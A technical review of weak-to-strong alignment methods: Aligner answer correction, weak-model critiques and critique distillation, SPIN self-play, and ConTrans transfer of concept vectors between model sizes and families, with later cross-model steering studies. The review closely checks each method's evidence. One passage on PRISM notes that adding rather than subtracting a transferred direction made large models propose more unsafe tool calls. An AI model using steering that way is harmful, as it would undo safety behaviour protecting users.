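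GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections in Aligner's main dataset, following written principles about being helpful, harmless and honest. Aligner therefore learns its standards from people and much larger models, and then applies them with little compute.

In its main use, Aligner rewrites the large model's finished answer. The large model's weights do not change, and its owner doesn't need to reveal its logits. One trained Aligner can be used with many models. The table gives the percentage change in ratings after the 7B Aligner rewrote the answers. Paired figures come from two sets of safety-related questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

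| Model that wrote the answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reliability on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6 / +16.3 | +25.8 / +28.0 | −1.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | +34.9 / +38.2 | +47.0 / +70.7 | +11.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +5.2 / −6.6 | +2.4 / +4.1 | +9.1 |
| Average of 11 models | +27.6 / +16.1 | +21.2 / +26.4 | +4.0 |

Alpaca, which had no safety training, improved most. Llama 2 70B Chat had already been through extensive safety training and gained little, and on HarmfulQA its answers became less helpful. The paper gives the average gain in helpfulness as 68.9% in one place, based on tests of empathy and of reasoning about dialogues, and as 21.9% in another, based on the helpfulness results in the table.

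A large model can also revise its own answers. When GPT-4 criticised and rewrote its answers, their helpfulness rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% with the 7B Aligner. Harmlessness rose by 15.3% with self-revision and by 26.9% with Aligner. The small model therefore helped most clearly on safety, where its training data had supplied specific standards.

Ji and colleagues also found a direction in Aligner's hidden states that controls how much it rewrites. Adding more or less of this vector moved its output almost linearly between copying the original answer and revising it heavily.

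Aligner takes few resources to train. Ji and colleagues estimate that tuning a 70B model with DPO takes 11.25 times the training resources of a 7B Aligner, and that RLHF takes 22.5 times. But Aligner slows down every answer, because the small model has to read the answer and write it out again. *Stream Aligner* (2025) instead corrects one sentence at a time, and the large model continues from the corrected text. This method also depends less on the corrector's ability, because the large model can build on each correction.

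### Corrections as training data

The same small model can produce data for training the large one. The large model answers a question, Aligner rewrites the answer, and the two versions form a preference pair, with the rewrite preferred. The large model is then trained on these pairs with DPO or RLHF, and the process can repeat with its new answers. Because the rejected answers are the model's own recent ones, the pairs stay close to what it currently writes. After training, the large model runs without Aligner, but training it requires access to its weights.

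Ji and colleagues ran three rounds of this on a 7B model. Both safety and helpfulness improved, whereas three rounds of ordinary preference training made the answers more helpful but left them unsafe. Because the trained model was only 7B, the experiment doesn't show that a small corrector can train a much larger model. The procedure also assumes that every rewritten answer is better than the original. If Aligner makes an answer worse, as it sometimes did with Llama 2 70B Chat, training would teach the large model to prefer the worse version.

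### Critiques that leave the solving to the strong model

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model only suggests a direction for revision. Its comment might be that the reasoning is incomplete or that a boundary case needs checking. It doesn't need to have the answer or find every mistake. The main requirement is that the comment should not mislead.

The first experiments involved no training. The strong model answered a question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, critiques from a 3.8B Phi-4 model raised the 14B version's accuracy only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, the 14B model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On AIME problems, critiques from Qwen3-1.7B raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.7% to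 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60.

The researchers also allowed up to 16 attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Each attempt with a critique makes the strong model write two answers, so eight such attempts are a fairer match for 16 ordinary ones:

| Test | Strong model alone, 16 attempts | With critiques, 8 attempts | With critiques, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
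| GPQA Diamond | 83.8 | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 77.8 | 88.1 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

On that basis, the critiques still help a lot on IFEval and a little on GPQA, but not on AIME.

It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from the content of the critiques. Where possible, the researchers picked critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on all 16 answers. On GPQA, the score fell to 83.3%, slightly below the strong model alone. On IFEval it was still 88.0%, so most of the gain remained even with the worst critiques. A second attempt at following the instructions may be enough to fix many of these answers. The experiment didn't have the strong model revise without a critique, which would have tested this.

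### On-policy critique distillation

Asking for a critique every time is slow, so Jin and colleagues train the strong model to write as if it had already received one. The teacher that scores its text is the strong model itself, with the critique added to its input, instead of a pair of small models. Each round has six steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model writes a critique of each answer.
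3. The strong model revises each answer with the help of its critique.
4. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.
5. For each critique that remains, a frozen copy of the strong model reads the question, the critique and the original answer, and computes the probability of every possible next token along the way. The trainable model does the same without the critique.
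6. An optimiser adjusts the trainable model to bring its probabilities closer to those of the frozen copy.

The updated model then writes new answers, with new mistakes for the weak model to criticise. The loss for one original answer y is

L = sum over t of KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_frozen(· | x, f, y_<t) )

where f is the critique and y_<t is the part of the answer before token t.

Suppose the original answer omits the n = 0 case, and the weak model's critique mentions boundary cases. Without the critique, the strong model might give a 10% chance to a token that begins a check of that case at the point where the answer moved on too early. With the critique in its context, the chance might be 60%. Training moves the 10% towards 60%, so the strong model becomes more likely to make the check unprompted, even if the critique doesn't include the result of the check.

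In the alignment experiment, the 3.8B model's critiques raised the 14B model's average IFEval score from 61.6% to a best of 68.7%, and it was still 68.7% at the last measurement. The gain in the reasoning experiment was much less stable. Qwen3-1.7B-Base criticised Qwen3-4B-Base on 129 GPQA questions, and the researchers tested the larger model on 121 others. Its average rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the sixth round but fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The researchers highlight the best scores, which they selected using the test questions, so the lasting gain in reasoning may be only about one point.

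The finished model runs without critiques, but the strong model has to write 16 answers per question before each round of training. Filtering also requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct. That weakens the claim that the method can supervise tasks people can't judge, because anyone with correct answers could train on them directly. The main results compare the student only with its starting point, so they don't show whether critiques would work better than direct training.

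### Solving, repairing and pointing out

A small model can write a useful solution without getting the answer right, provided its approach is worth copying, although writing solutions seems the hardest of the three tasks. The student learns to imitate the whole solution, including its flaws, with no indication of which steps the teacher had low confidence in.

To correct a stronger model's answer, a small model has to identify what is wrong with an answer that may be better than anything it could produce, then fix it without damaging the rest. When Aligner works after generation, its output is final, so any mistake it introduces reaches the reader. Correction by a small model suits faults that it can learn to recognise, such as an unsafe instruction or an unhelpful refusal. It seems much less suitable for a long proof, where the small model might fail to understand a correct step and replace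 it.

Pointing out a possible problem demands less of the weak model than writing a solution or a correction, because the strong model can reject a bad comment and does all the repair work itself. But the strong model must already be able to find the right answer when a critique prompts it to look again. A solution or a correction could supply a fact that the strong model lacks, while a critique that only points out a problem can't. Misleading comments remain a risk, and without an answer key someone would need another way to filter them. Jin and colleagues list better estimates of critique quality as future work.

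### Self-play against an earlier version

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) use the previous version of the same model as the "weak" model. Their method, SPIN, starts with a fine-tuned model and a set of questions with reference answers, which they describe as written by people. In each round, the current model answers the questions, and its answers serve as negative examples in training the next version to favour the reference answers.

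For a reference answer y and the earlier version's answer y′, the objective is to reduce

L = E[ℓ(λ · log(p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x)) − λ · log(p_new(y′|x) / p_old(y′|x)))]

with ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)). The two log ratios are implicit rewards, and λ sets how strongly they count. Before training, the new and old versions are identical, both ratios are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the reference answer and halves that of the model's own answer, then with λ at 1 the loss falls to about 0.22. DPO uses the same loss, but it needs someone to judge which of two answers is better, while SPIN always prefers the reference answer.

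Under ideal training, the next version is

p_new ∝ p_old · (p_reference / p_old)^(1/λ)

This has the same form as the targets built from a better and a worse small model, with the reference answers in place of the better model and the student's old version in place of the worse one. Once the student's answers follow the same distribution as the references, the ratio is 1 and training no longer changes the student. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reference answers limit how good the result can be.

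The test of SPIN started with a 7B model that had already trained on UltraChat, a dialogue dataset, and used 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. The model's average on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds, with gains of 2.7 points in the first, 1.3 in the second and about 1.0 in the last two combined. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the same data added less than one point. However, OpenAI's models, rather than people, had generated the reference answers, so the 7B model was learning from a stronger source throughout.

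SPIN can also become unstable as it approaches its ceiling. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, point out that when the model's answer is identical to the reference, the two log ratios cancel and the loss stays at log 2 whatever the weights are, so it no longer favours one model over another. They add a second comparison, which trains the model to prefer its recent answers to those of the first version. These two sets of answers still differ when the recent ones match the references. Their method matched ordinary fine-tuning while using a quarter of the reference answers. *SPACE* (2025) treats the reference answers and the model's own answers separately in training instead of relying on the gap between them. Both methods need fewer reference answers but still need some.

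## Moving a concept vector from a small model to a large one with ConTrans

ConTrans passes a vector, rather than text, from the small model to the large one. It finds a vector for a concept in the hidden states of a small aligned model, translates it into the hidden-state space of a large base model, and adds it to the large model's hidden states as that model runs. Dong and colleagues used aligned models with 7 billion parameters to guide base models with 13 to 70 billion, without changing the weights of either.

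### Extracting the vector

The researchers start with pairs of texts, one positive and one negative, that differ mainly in the concept. The small model reads each text, and they save the hidden state of its last token at every layer. With N pairs, the concept vector at layer k is the average difference:

v_k = (1/N) · sum of (h_k(positive) − h_k(negative)) over all pairs

The two texts in a pair may also differ in topic or wording. Averaging tends to cancel these differences because they vary from pair to pair, but it keeps any difference that all the pairs share, including unwanted ones. For example, if the positive texts were always longer, the vector would partly represent length.

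For honesty, both texts in a pair contain the same question. One begins with the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "dishonest". The vector therefore captures how the small model's hidden state changes when it is told to play an honest person rather than a dishonest one. This change may not match the difference between true and false statements.

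The fairness vector comes from ToxiGen, a collection of prompts about social groups. The positive texts are prompts labelled non-toxic, and the negative texts are those labelled toxic. For an emotion such as fear, the positive texts describe frightening situations without naming the emotion, and the negative texts describe situations that fit other emotions. The experiments used 200 examples per emotion, though 20 gave good results.

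### Fitting a map between two models

A hidden state in Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers in the 7B model, 5,120 in the 13B model and 8,192 in the 70B model. To translate between them, Dong and colleagues run the same 2,000 texts through both models. They put the small model's hidden states in the rows of a matrix X and the large model's hidden states in the matching rows of a matrix Y. The map F is the matrix that brings X as close as possible to Y:

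F = the matrix that minimises ‖XF − Y‖²

This is ordinary least squares. If X has enough independent rows, the solution is

F = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

The researchers compute F through a singular value decomposition of X, which is numerically more stable. They found that this generally worked better than gradient descent. The translated concept vector is then v̂ = vF.

ConTrans calls its map F affine, but an affine map would also add a fixed offset, as the one in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) does. The concept vector doesn't need an offset, because it is a difference between hidden states and an offset added to both would cancel out. Leaving the offset out of the fit could still distort F, because F is then also fitted to any difference between the two models' average hidden states.

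The fit uses hidden states from the base versions of both models, while the vector comes from the small model's aligned version. This assumes that alignment training left the small model's hidden-state space mostly unchanged. Du and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption is more likely to hold for truth than for refusing harmful requests, because the refusal direction changed in post-training.

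In the last step, the translated vector joins whatever the large model's layer adds to the residual stream:

h_k = h_(k−1) + (output of layer k) + α · v̂_k

The strength α controls how far the vector pushes the hidden state. If the software adds a vector at several layers, the additions accumulate.

### The steps in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states in both models have only two numbers, and that two pairs of texts give these states in the small model:

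| Pair | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (0, 5) | (2, −1) |

The average difference is (2, 0). The second number rose in one pair and fell by the same amount in the other, so the changes cancel, and the honesty vector points along the first number.

To fit the map, both models read three neutral texts:

| Text | Small model | Large model | Prediction from the fitted map |
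|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2.1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (−1, 2.3) | (−1, 2.2) |

No matrix fits all three texts exactly. The least-squares solution has the rows (0, 2.1) and (−1, 0.1), and its prediction for each text is off by 0.1 in one number. The first row translates one unit of the small model's first number, so the honesty vector (2, 0) becomes 2 × (0, 2.1) = (0, 4.2).

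With α at 0.5, ConTrans adds (0, 2.1) to the large model's hidden state, which turns a state of (1, 1) into (1, 3.1). The second number represents honesty in the large model. Copying the small model's vector (2, 0) without translation would have shifted the hidden state in a direction unrelated to honesty.

### How many hidden states, and which layers

A map from 4,096 dimensions is determined only if the fit includes at least 4,096 independent hidden states. The 2,000 texts come from WikiSplit, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences, and the ConTrans paper doesn't report how many hidden states it uses from each text. If the fit used every token's hidden state, 2,000 texts of 30 tokens would provide 60,000 states, which should be enough. If it used only the last token's, as ConTrans does when extracting the vector, there would be 2,000 states, and infinitely many maps would fit them perfectly.

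The decomposition can still produce a map in the second case if it leaves out the zero singular values. This gives the smallest matrix that fits, which maps to zero every direction that the 2,000 states don't cover. In the two-dimensional example, fitting on text 1 alone would give the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). The honesty vector would become (0, 4), close to the earlier result, but a concept vector that lay along the small model's second number would become zero.

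The method might still work, because concept vectors are themselves differences between hidden states and so probably lie mostly in directions that ordinary text also uses. Dong and colleagues assume that a concept occupies a small part of the space that the models share. But with so few states, a perfect fit on the WikiSplit texts wouldn't show how well the map translates a new vector.

The paper also doesn't explain how to pair layers when the two models differ in depth. Its formulas use the same layer index k for both, but Llama 2 has 32 layers at 7B, 40 at 13B and 80 at 70B. Pairing layers by number would leave the last 48 layers of the 70B model without a vector from the 7B model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a later transfer method, pairs layers by relative depth, which would match layer 16 of 32 with layer 40 of 80.

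Pairing layers by relative depth is reasonable but may be too simple. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learned the pairing from data and found that each layer of the target model generally drew on several layers of the source. Much of the weight fell on layers at a similar relative depth, but when the models had different depths, the pairing deviated from this pattern around the middle of the network. Anyone reproducing ConTrans from the paper has to choose the pairing themselves, and the choice could affect the results.

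### A first test with emotions

Dong and colleagues first moved emotion vectors from Llama 1 7B to the 13B and 65B versions. They had the larger model label short scenarios with one of six emotions. Each test scenario described a different emotion from the vector's, so the model rarely chose the vector's emotion without steering. For a scenario about receiving an unexpected token of appreciation, the 13B model output "happiness" without steering and "fear" when the 7B model's fear vector was added.

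The models named the target emotion more often as α increased, which is good evidence that the vector still carries the concept after translation. However, the reported "accuracy" is how often steering produces the intended wrong answer, and the models only had to choose between six words.

The researchers also plotted the 13B model's hidden states before and after adding the fear vector. States for all six emotions moved towards fear, and the other five ended up close to the model's original fear states. Some of this is expected, because adding the same vector to every state moves them all in the same direction. But that alone would not bring the states closer together, so the convergence suggests that later layers process the shifted states as fear.

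The happiness vector made the tokens "bright" and "positive" more likely and "anger" and "violence" less likely. The honesty vector showed no such pattern, and the tokens it promoted most often were word fragments with no apparent connection to honesty. Dong and colleagues plausibly attribute this to honesty being more abstract, but nobody can confirm from these tokens what the honesty vector represents.

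### Truthfulness compared with proxy-tuning

To measure truthfulness, the researchers used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. They appended each possible answer to the question and counted the one with the highest probability as the model's choice. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for six base models. The guidance always comes from 7B models of the same series.

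| Base model | Untuned | Proxy-tuning | ConTrans | Vector from the aligned model of the same size | Aligned model of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 17.9 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 35.9 | 36.8 |
| Code Llama 13B | 17.3 | 26.1 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| Llama 1 13B | 19.0 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 23.3 | 36.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.1 | 31.8 | 33.9 | 28.0 | 30.2 |
| Code Llama 70B | 19.6 | 25.7 | 33.4 | 26.2 | 23.7 |
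| Llama 1 65B | 17.4 | 30.5 | 31.8 | – | – |

ConTrans scored higher than proxy-tuning on all six, by an average of 4 points. It led by 5.9, 6.8 and 7.7 points on three of them and only narrowly on the others. The 0.2-point lead on Llama 1 13B is about two questions.

The steered models also outscored the 7B models that supplied their vectors. Llama 2 7B chat alone answers 31.2% of the questions correctly, so PGR is about 95% for the steered 13B model and about −11% for the proxy-tuned one. The gap closed is 98% for ConTrans and 67% for proxy-tuning. PGR is not meaningful at 70B because the aligned 70B model scored slightly below the aligned 7B one.

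Putting an instruction in the prompt, such as telling the model not to lie, hardly worked. Llama 2 13B fell from 17.9% to 15.9%, and the other models changed by at most about 3 points. These are base models, so prompting is a weak baseline.

More surprisingly, the vector from the 7B model beat the vector from the larger aligned model in four of the five cases where both exist, even though the larger model's vector needs no translation between sizes. Fitting the map might have removed some noise from the small model's vector, or the extracted vectors might vary a lot in quality.

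### The questions behind the honesty vector

Dong and colleagues built the honesty vector in these tests from TruthfulQA's own questions, without the answers. ConTrans therefore used the test questions before the evaluation, which proxy-tuning did not.

To see how much this mattered, they built a second honesty vector by putting the same two instructions in front of facts about the world that GPT-4 had written. These are the results for Llama 2, with both vectors taken from the 7B chat model:

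| Model | Without steering | Vector from TruthfulQA questions | Vector from other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B base | 17.9 | 36.5 | 21.8 |
| 70B base | 22.1 | 33.9 | 25.1 |
| 13B chat | 36.8 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| 70B chat | 30.2 | 30.5 | 32.9 |

The second vector raised the 13B base model's score by 3.9 points instead of 18.6, and the 70B base model's by 3.0 instead of 11.8. These gains support the paper's claim that vectors from other data also work, but they are about four-fifths smaller at 13B and three-quarters smaller at 70B. Both scores are also below those of proxy-tuning, which reached 30.6% and 31.8% on the same models. ConTrans's lead over proxy-tuning on Llama 2 therefore depends on having the test questions.

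The loss may come from where the hidden state is taken rather than from the topics of the questions. A vector built from questions uses the hidden state just before the model answers, which is also where the model must favour the truthful option in the test. A vector built from facts uses the hidden state at the end of a completed statement. Building a vector from unrelated questions would separate the two explanations.

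The chat models, however, gained slightly more from the vector based on other facts than from the one based on TruthfulQA, though both gains were only a few points. Other results for chat models are inconsistent. When the researchers used TruthfulQA's questions to extract an honesty vector from Llama 2 13B chat itself, adding it lowered the model's score from 36.8% to 29.8%. The model's own vector from other facts raised the score to 38.1%. An honesty vector can apparently make a model less truthful, depending on details that the experiments don't explain.

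Dong and colleagues also extracted honesty vectors from 7B base models, which had no alignment training, and report that these improved truthfulness considerably. One such vector raised Llama 2 70B chat's truthfulness score from 30.2% to 35.3%, while the vector from the 7B chat model raised it only to 30.5%. The researchers suggest that alignment training mostly activates honesty the model already has. If so, the small model doesn't always need to be better aligned than the large one, and some apparent transfer of alignment is the transfer of a concept both models learned in pretraining.

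### Toxicity

The results on toxicity are weaker. In ToxiGen, each prompt lists hateful statements about a social group, and the model has to continue without adding another. A separate classifier judges whether the reply is toxic. The researchers chose α from a range of 0.3 to 1.5 on a small set of held-out prompts. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies, so lower is better:

| Base model | Untuned | Vector from 7B base | Vector from 7B aligned | Aligned model of the same size |
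|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 91.8 | 89.5 | 34.1 | 0.1 |
| Code Llama 13B | 79.2 | 75.6 | 55.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1 13B | 88.7 | 81.5 | 54.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 90.6 | 84.7 | 39.9 | 0.0 |
| Code Llama 70B | 88.8 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 93.3 |
| Llama 1 65B | 89.1 | 80.2 | 64.2 | – |

Steering with the aligned 7B vector cut toxicity substantially in every model, but on average half of the replies were still toxic. The steered Llama 2 models gave toxic replies more than a third of the time, while the aligned ones almost never did. Two of the aligned models had very high toxicity scores because they tended to copy the toxic prompt word for word.

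Unlike the honesty vector, the fairness vector had to come from an aligned model to work well. In five of the six models, the vector from the untuned 7B model reduced toxicity only slightly. This fits the change Du and colleagues found in the refusal direction.

The vector translated from the 7B model was also less effective here than one from an aligned model of the same size as the target. Among the 13B models, toxicity fell to between 15.5% and 25.2% with the same-size vector, compared with 34.1% to 55.2% with the translated one.

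A larger α could reduce toxicity to zero, but the replies often became incoherent, so the reported results are a compromise between toxicity and coherence. To check for damage, the researchers measured perplexity on 2,000 samples of web text, which is only an indirect measure of the quality of a model's replies. For Llama 2 13B, it rose from 13.6 to 14.7, still well below the chat model's 19.5. For Llama 2 70B, the reported perplexity is identical to two decimal places with and without the translated vector. This is surprising, because the vector more than halved the model's toxic replies. The 70B chat model's own vector raised perplexity from 11.85 to 12.13.

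ConTrans did worse than proxy-tuning on toxicity in four of the six models. In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning lowered toxic replies from 70.4% to 0.1% for Llama 2 13B. The ConTrans tests used a different set-up, in which the same base model gave toxic replies 91.8% of the time. The untuned 13B model also chose the right answer on TruthfulQA 38.6% of the time in the proxy-tuning experiments but 17.9% of the time in the ConTrans ones. Scores can therefore be compared only within each paper.

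Two example replies suggest why proxy-tuning does better at this. After a list of hateful statements about disabled people, the proxy-tuned 13B model declined to continue and objected to the statements. After a similar list about Jewish people, the 13B model steered with ConTrans stopped writing insults but went on generalising about Jewish people in milder terms. Proxy-tuning's logit difference carries the chat model's whole response to such a prompt, including the refusal and its wording, whereas ConTrans's fairness vector carries only the average difference between toxic and harmless statements. The vector can therefore make a continuation less hostile without making the model stop.

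### Vectors from other model families

ConTrans doesn't require the two models to share a vocabulary, so in principle it can work with pairs of models that proxy-tuning can't. Dong and colleagues tested this by moving honesty vectors from five aligned models into Llama 1 7B. All the models had about 7 billion parameters, so the experiment tested transfer between model families rather than from weak to strong.

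| Source of the vector | Base model of the source | Source's own TruthfulQA score | Llama 1 7B with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | Llama 2 | 42.6 | 30.2 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | Llama 2 | 33.5 | 25.1 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Llama 2 | 31.2 | 25.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma | 31.8 | 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | 35.1 | 21.4 |

All three sources built on Llama 2 gave better results than Gemma and Mistral, which come from other model families. Mistral was the least useful source, even though it was the second most truthful of the five on its own.

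The researchers point to similarities in architecture and in the amount of pretraining data. Mistral and Gemma were trained on far more text than Llama 1, so they may represent concepts differently. But the experiment used only two source models from other families and one target, so it can't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of architecture or tokenization. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, pairs that included Gemma also consistently aligned less well than others. Some model families may be harder to map onto the rest.

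### Whether the large model already has the concept

Dong and colleagues motivate ConTrans partly by the limits of ordinary steering, which takes a vector from the same model it steers. If that model lacks a clear version of the concept, no useful vector can be extracted from it. ConTrans imports the vector from another model, but their later experiments suggest that this doesn't solve the problem.

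The ConTrans researchers used five Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which share an architecture and training data. They moved emotion vectors from each model into each of the five and measured how often the steered model named the intended emotion. Almost all the improvement occurred between the three larger models. The two smallest, with 14 and 70 million parameters, neither helped the others as sources nor benefited as targets. The researchers think this happened because, in plots of the hidden states, different emotions form separate groups only in the models with 410 million parameters or more.

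They conclude that ConTrans probably shifts a model along a concept direction it already has rather than creating a new one. The failures as targets are the important evidence, because a source that lacks the concept would fail in either case. But a model with 14 million parameters can barely do the task, so it might fail to name the right emotion even if its hidden state had moved in the right direction.

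A second experiment avoids the difference in size. Dong and colleagues moved emotion vectors from the final checkpoint of Amber-7B into public checkpoints from earlier in its pretraining. The vectors had more effect on checkpoints that had trained on more text. The architecture was the same throughout, so the researchers attribute the difference entirely to pretraining. That seems right, but pretraining also makes each checkpoint more similar to the final one, which would make a vector easier to move even if the concept had been present from early on.

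If the conclusion is correct, ConTrans can change how readily a strong model expresses a concept but can't teach it one it never learned. It could still be useful for supervision, because a strong base model's pretraining data probably included many examples of honesty and fairness. The harder problem is that what counts as honest depends on the weak model and the chosen examples. If both contain the same misconception, the vector can't correct it.

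The method also changes only one concept at a time. Dong and colleagues leave open whether several vectors can be added without interfering with each other. They doubt that the method would improve coding or reasoning, because they know of no evidence that a single direction controls these abilities.

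## Later tests of carrying directions between models

Adding any large enough vector to a model's hidden states will change the model's answers. To test whether a small model's direction really steers a large one, researchers therefore need to compare it with a native direction, extracted from the large model itself, to see how much of the possible effect survives the transfer. They also need a random direction of the same length to measure how much of the effect is just disturbance. Not all the studies that followed ConTrans include both comparisons.

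### The claim of a shared space

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* turns the assumption behind such transfers into a formal claim. Take a source model S and a target model T that share a tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and training data. The claim is that each model has a layer for which, on any text like the training data,

h_T(x) ≈ A · h_S(x) + p

where A is a fixed matrix and p is a fixed offset. The reasoning is that both models learn the same features of the text but store them in spaces of different sizes, and A translates between the two. The hypothesis doesn't specify how close the approximation must be, so a mediocre fit can't refute it.

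The researchers fitted such a map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B on ten million tokens of general text. They used it to transfer steering vectors for 13 multiple-choice tasks on traits such as openness and narcissism. For each question, they scored the 9B model by the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Scores with the transferred and native vectors had an average correlation of 0.88, ranging from 0.73 to 0.98 across tasks. The researchers also transferred a direction that affects refusals and reported that it had the same effect as the native one, based on 15 responses at each strength.

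The correlations are less convincing than they look, because two unrelated vectors might also give a high correlation. If the 9B model strongly prefers one answer to a question, it will probably still prefer it under either vector, and with weak steering, both sets of scores are close to those of the unsteered model. The steering tests include no random vector for comparison. The printed formula also adds the offset p to each translated vector, although, as with ConTrans, such a vector needs no offset. If the code did the same, all the transferred vectors shared an extra component.

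The evidence for shared features has a similar problem. It comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states down into many separate features. Each model had 16,384 feature vectors, and the researchers used a linear map to predict the 2B model's vectors from the 9B model's. The total error (the square root of the summed squared errors) was about 114, much lower than for random matrices. But if each feature vector has length 1, as is usual in such autoencoders, the squared lengths add up to 16,384, and an error of 114 leaves 79% of that total unexplained. The map had 3,584 adjustable parameters for every 16,384 values it had to fit, so it would leave about 78% unexplained even if the two sets of features were unrelated. The random matrices may have given larger errors just because their entries were larger.

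Oozeer and colleagues (2025) independently studied the same kind of transfer in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. According to *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, they mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map and got mixed or negative results with affine maps. They also trained the map on the same data that produced the steering vectors. This should make the map fit best on the texts that matter for steering, so the poor affine results are a reason for caution about linear methods. Using the same data also makes it harder to know whether a map would work for a concept it wasn't trained on.

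### Reducing unsafe tool calls in larger models

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) included both native and random directions in *PRISM*. They studied tool calls, the structured commands a model issues to software such as a recruitment database. A model can refuse a harmful request in words and still propose the call that would carry it out.

To find the direction, the researchers compared a small model's hidden states on requests that more often led to unsafe calls with its states on requests that less often did. They then moved it to a larger model in the same family:

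1. Both models read 1,024 harmless requests, and the software saves one hidden state per request from a chosen layer of each model.
2. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which each model's saved states vary most and keeps the top 256.
3. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, predicts the large model's 256 coordinates from the small model's.
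4. The software converts the small model's direction into its 256 coordinates, applies the fitted coefficients, expands the result to the large model's full width and rescales it to length 1.
5. The software subtracts a multiple of this vector from the large model's hidden state at every token.

The test had 40 harmful scenarios in five languages, with four responses to each version. Before steering, Ministral 3 14B proposed unsafe calls in 18.6% of responses and Llama 3.1 70B in 48.4%. The table shows how many percentage points that rate changed when vectors of equal length were subtracted at the same layer, so more negative is better.

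| Direction | Ministral 3 14B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred from the 8B model | −7.7 | −35.2 |
| Native | −10.5 | −29.9 |
| Three random directions | −0.5 to +1.6 | −1.0 to +0.8 |
| Native, with shuffled labels | +6.8 | −17.6 |
| Native, for making any tool call | −10.3 | −28.4 |

The transferred direction clearly beat the random ones and did about as well as the native one, slightly worse in Ministral and slightly better in Llama. The native direction lowered Ministral's accuracy on ordinary tool tasks by 3.4 points, compared with 0.8 for the transferred one. The researchers could not test a reduction with a third pair, Qwen3.5 9B and 27B, because the 27B model proposed no relevant calls in the tuning scenarios. Adding the directions instead of subtracting them made the larger models less safe, so the technique could also be misused.

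The last two rows make the result harder to interpret. For the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the unsafe labels among groups of related requests, and in Llama the resulting direction still had half the effect of the transferred one. Beating a random direction is a fairly easy test, because even the shuffled direction combines real hidden states and so reflects how the model's states vary, while a random vector mostly doesn't.

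The direction for making any tool call did nearly as well as the one for unsafe calls. On harmful requests, calling a tool usually means complying with the request, so the two directions are almost the same. But Llama's accuracy on ordinary tool tasks was unchanged, so the transferred direction didn't simply stop the models from using tools.

The size of the effect also depends on which language model judged the responses. For Llama 70B, the reduction was 12.4 points with one judge and 38.6 with another. The two judges disagreed on 59% of the 952 responses that both assessed, and no human checked the labels.

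The small Llama model was less safe than the large one and made unsafe calls in 69.5% of its unsteered responses. It could still supply a useful direction because the method needs only a contrast between its better and worse responses, much as the logit difference between two weak models can improve a stronger one. A model that misbehaves more often also provides more examples for the contrast. But Bonás and colleagues had to run the large model on harmful scenarios to choose the layer and the strength. A developer could use the same data to extract a direction from the large model itself, so the transfer saves less than it might appear to.

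### Across model families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, carried directions between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, going both ways for each pair. They fitted the maps with ridge regression on 12,800 Wikipedia passages. They chose the steering strengths so that every vector changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. This is a fairer comparison than giving every vector the same length, because a vector can't score better just by disturbing the model more.

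For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred vectors kept between 44% and 93% of the native vectors' effect. A third vector made the models say "I don't know" more often. On questions where a model's wrong answers were unstable, the native vector raised the rate of such replies by 44 points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random vector. The transferred vectors kept 30% to 79% of the native gain, so the worst may have been little better than a random vector.

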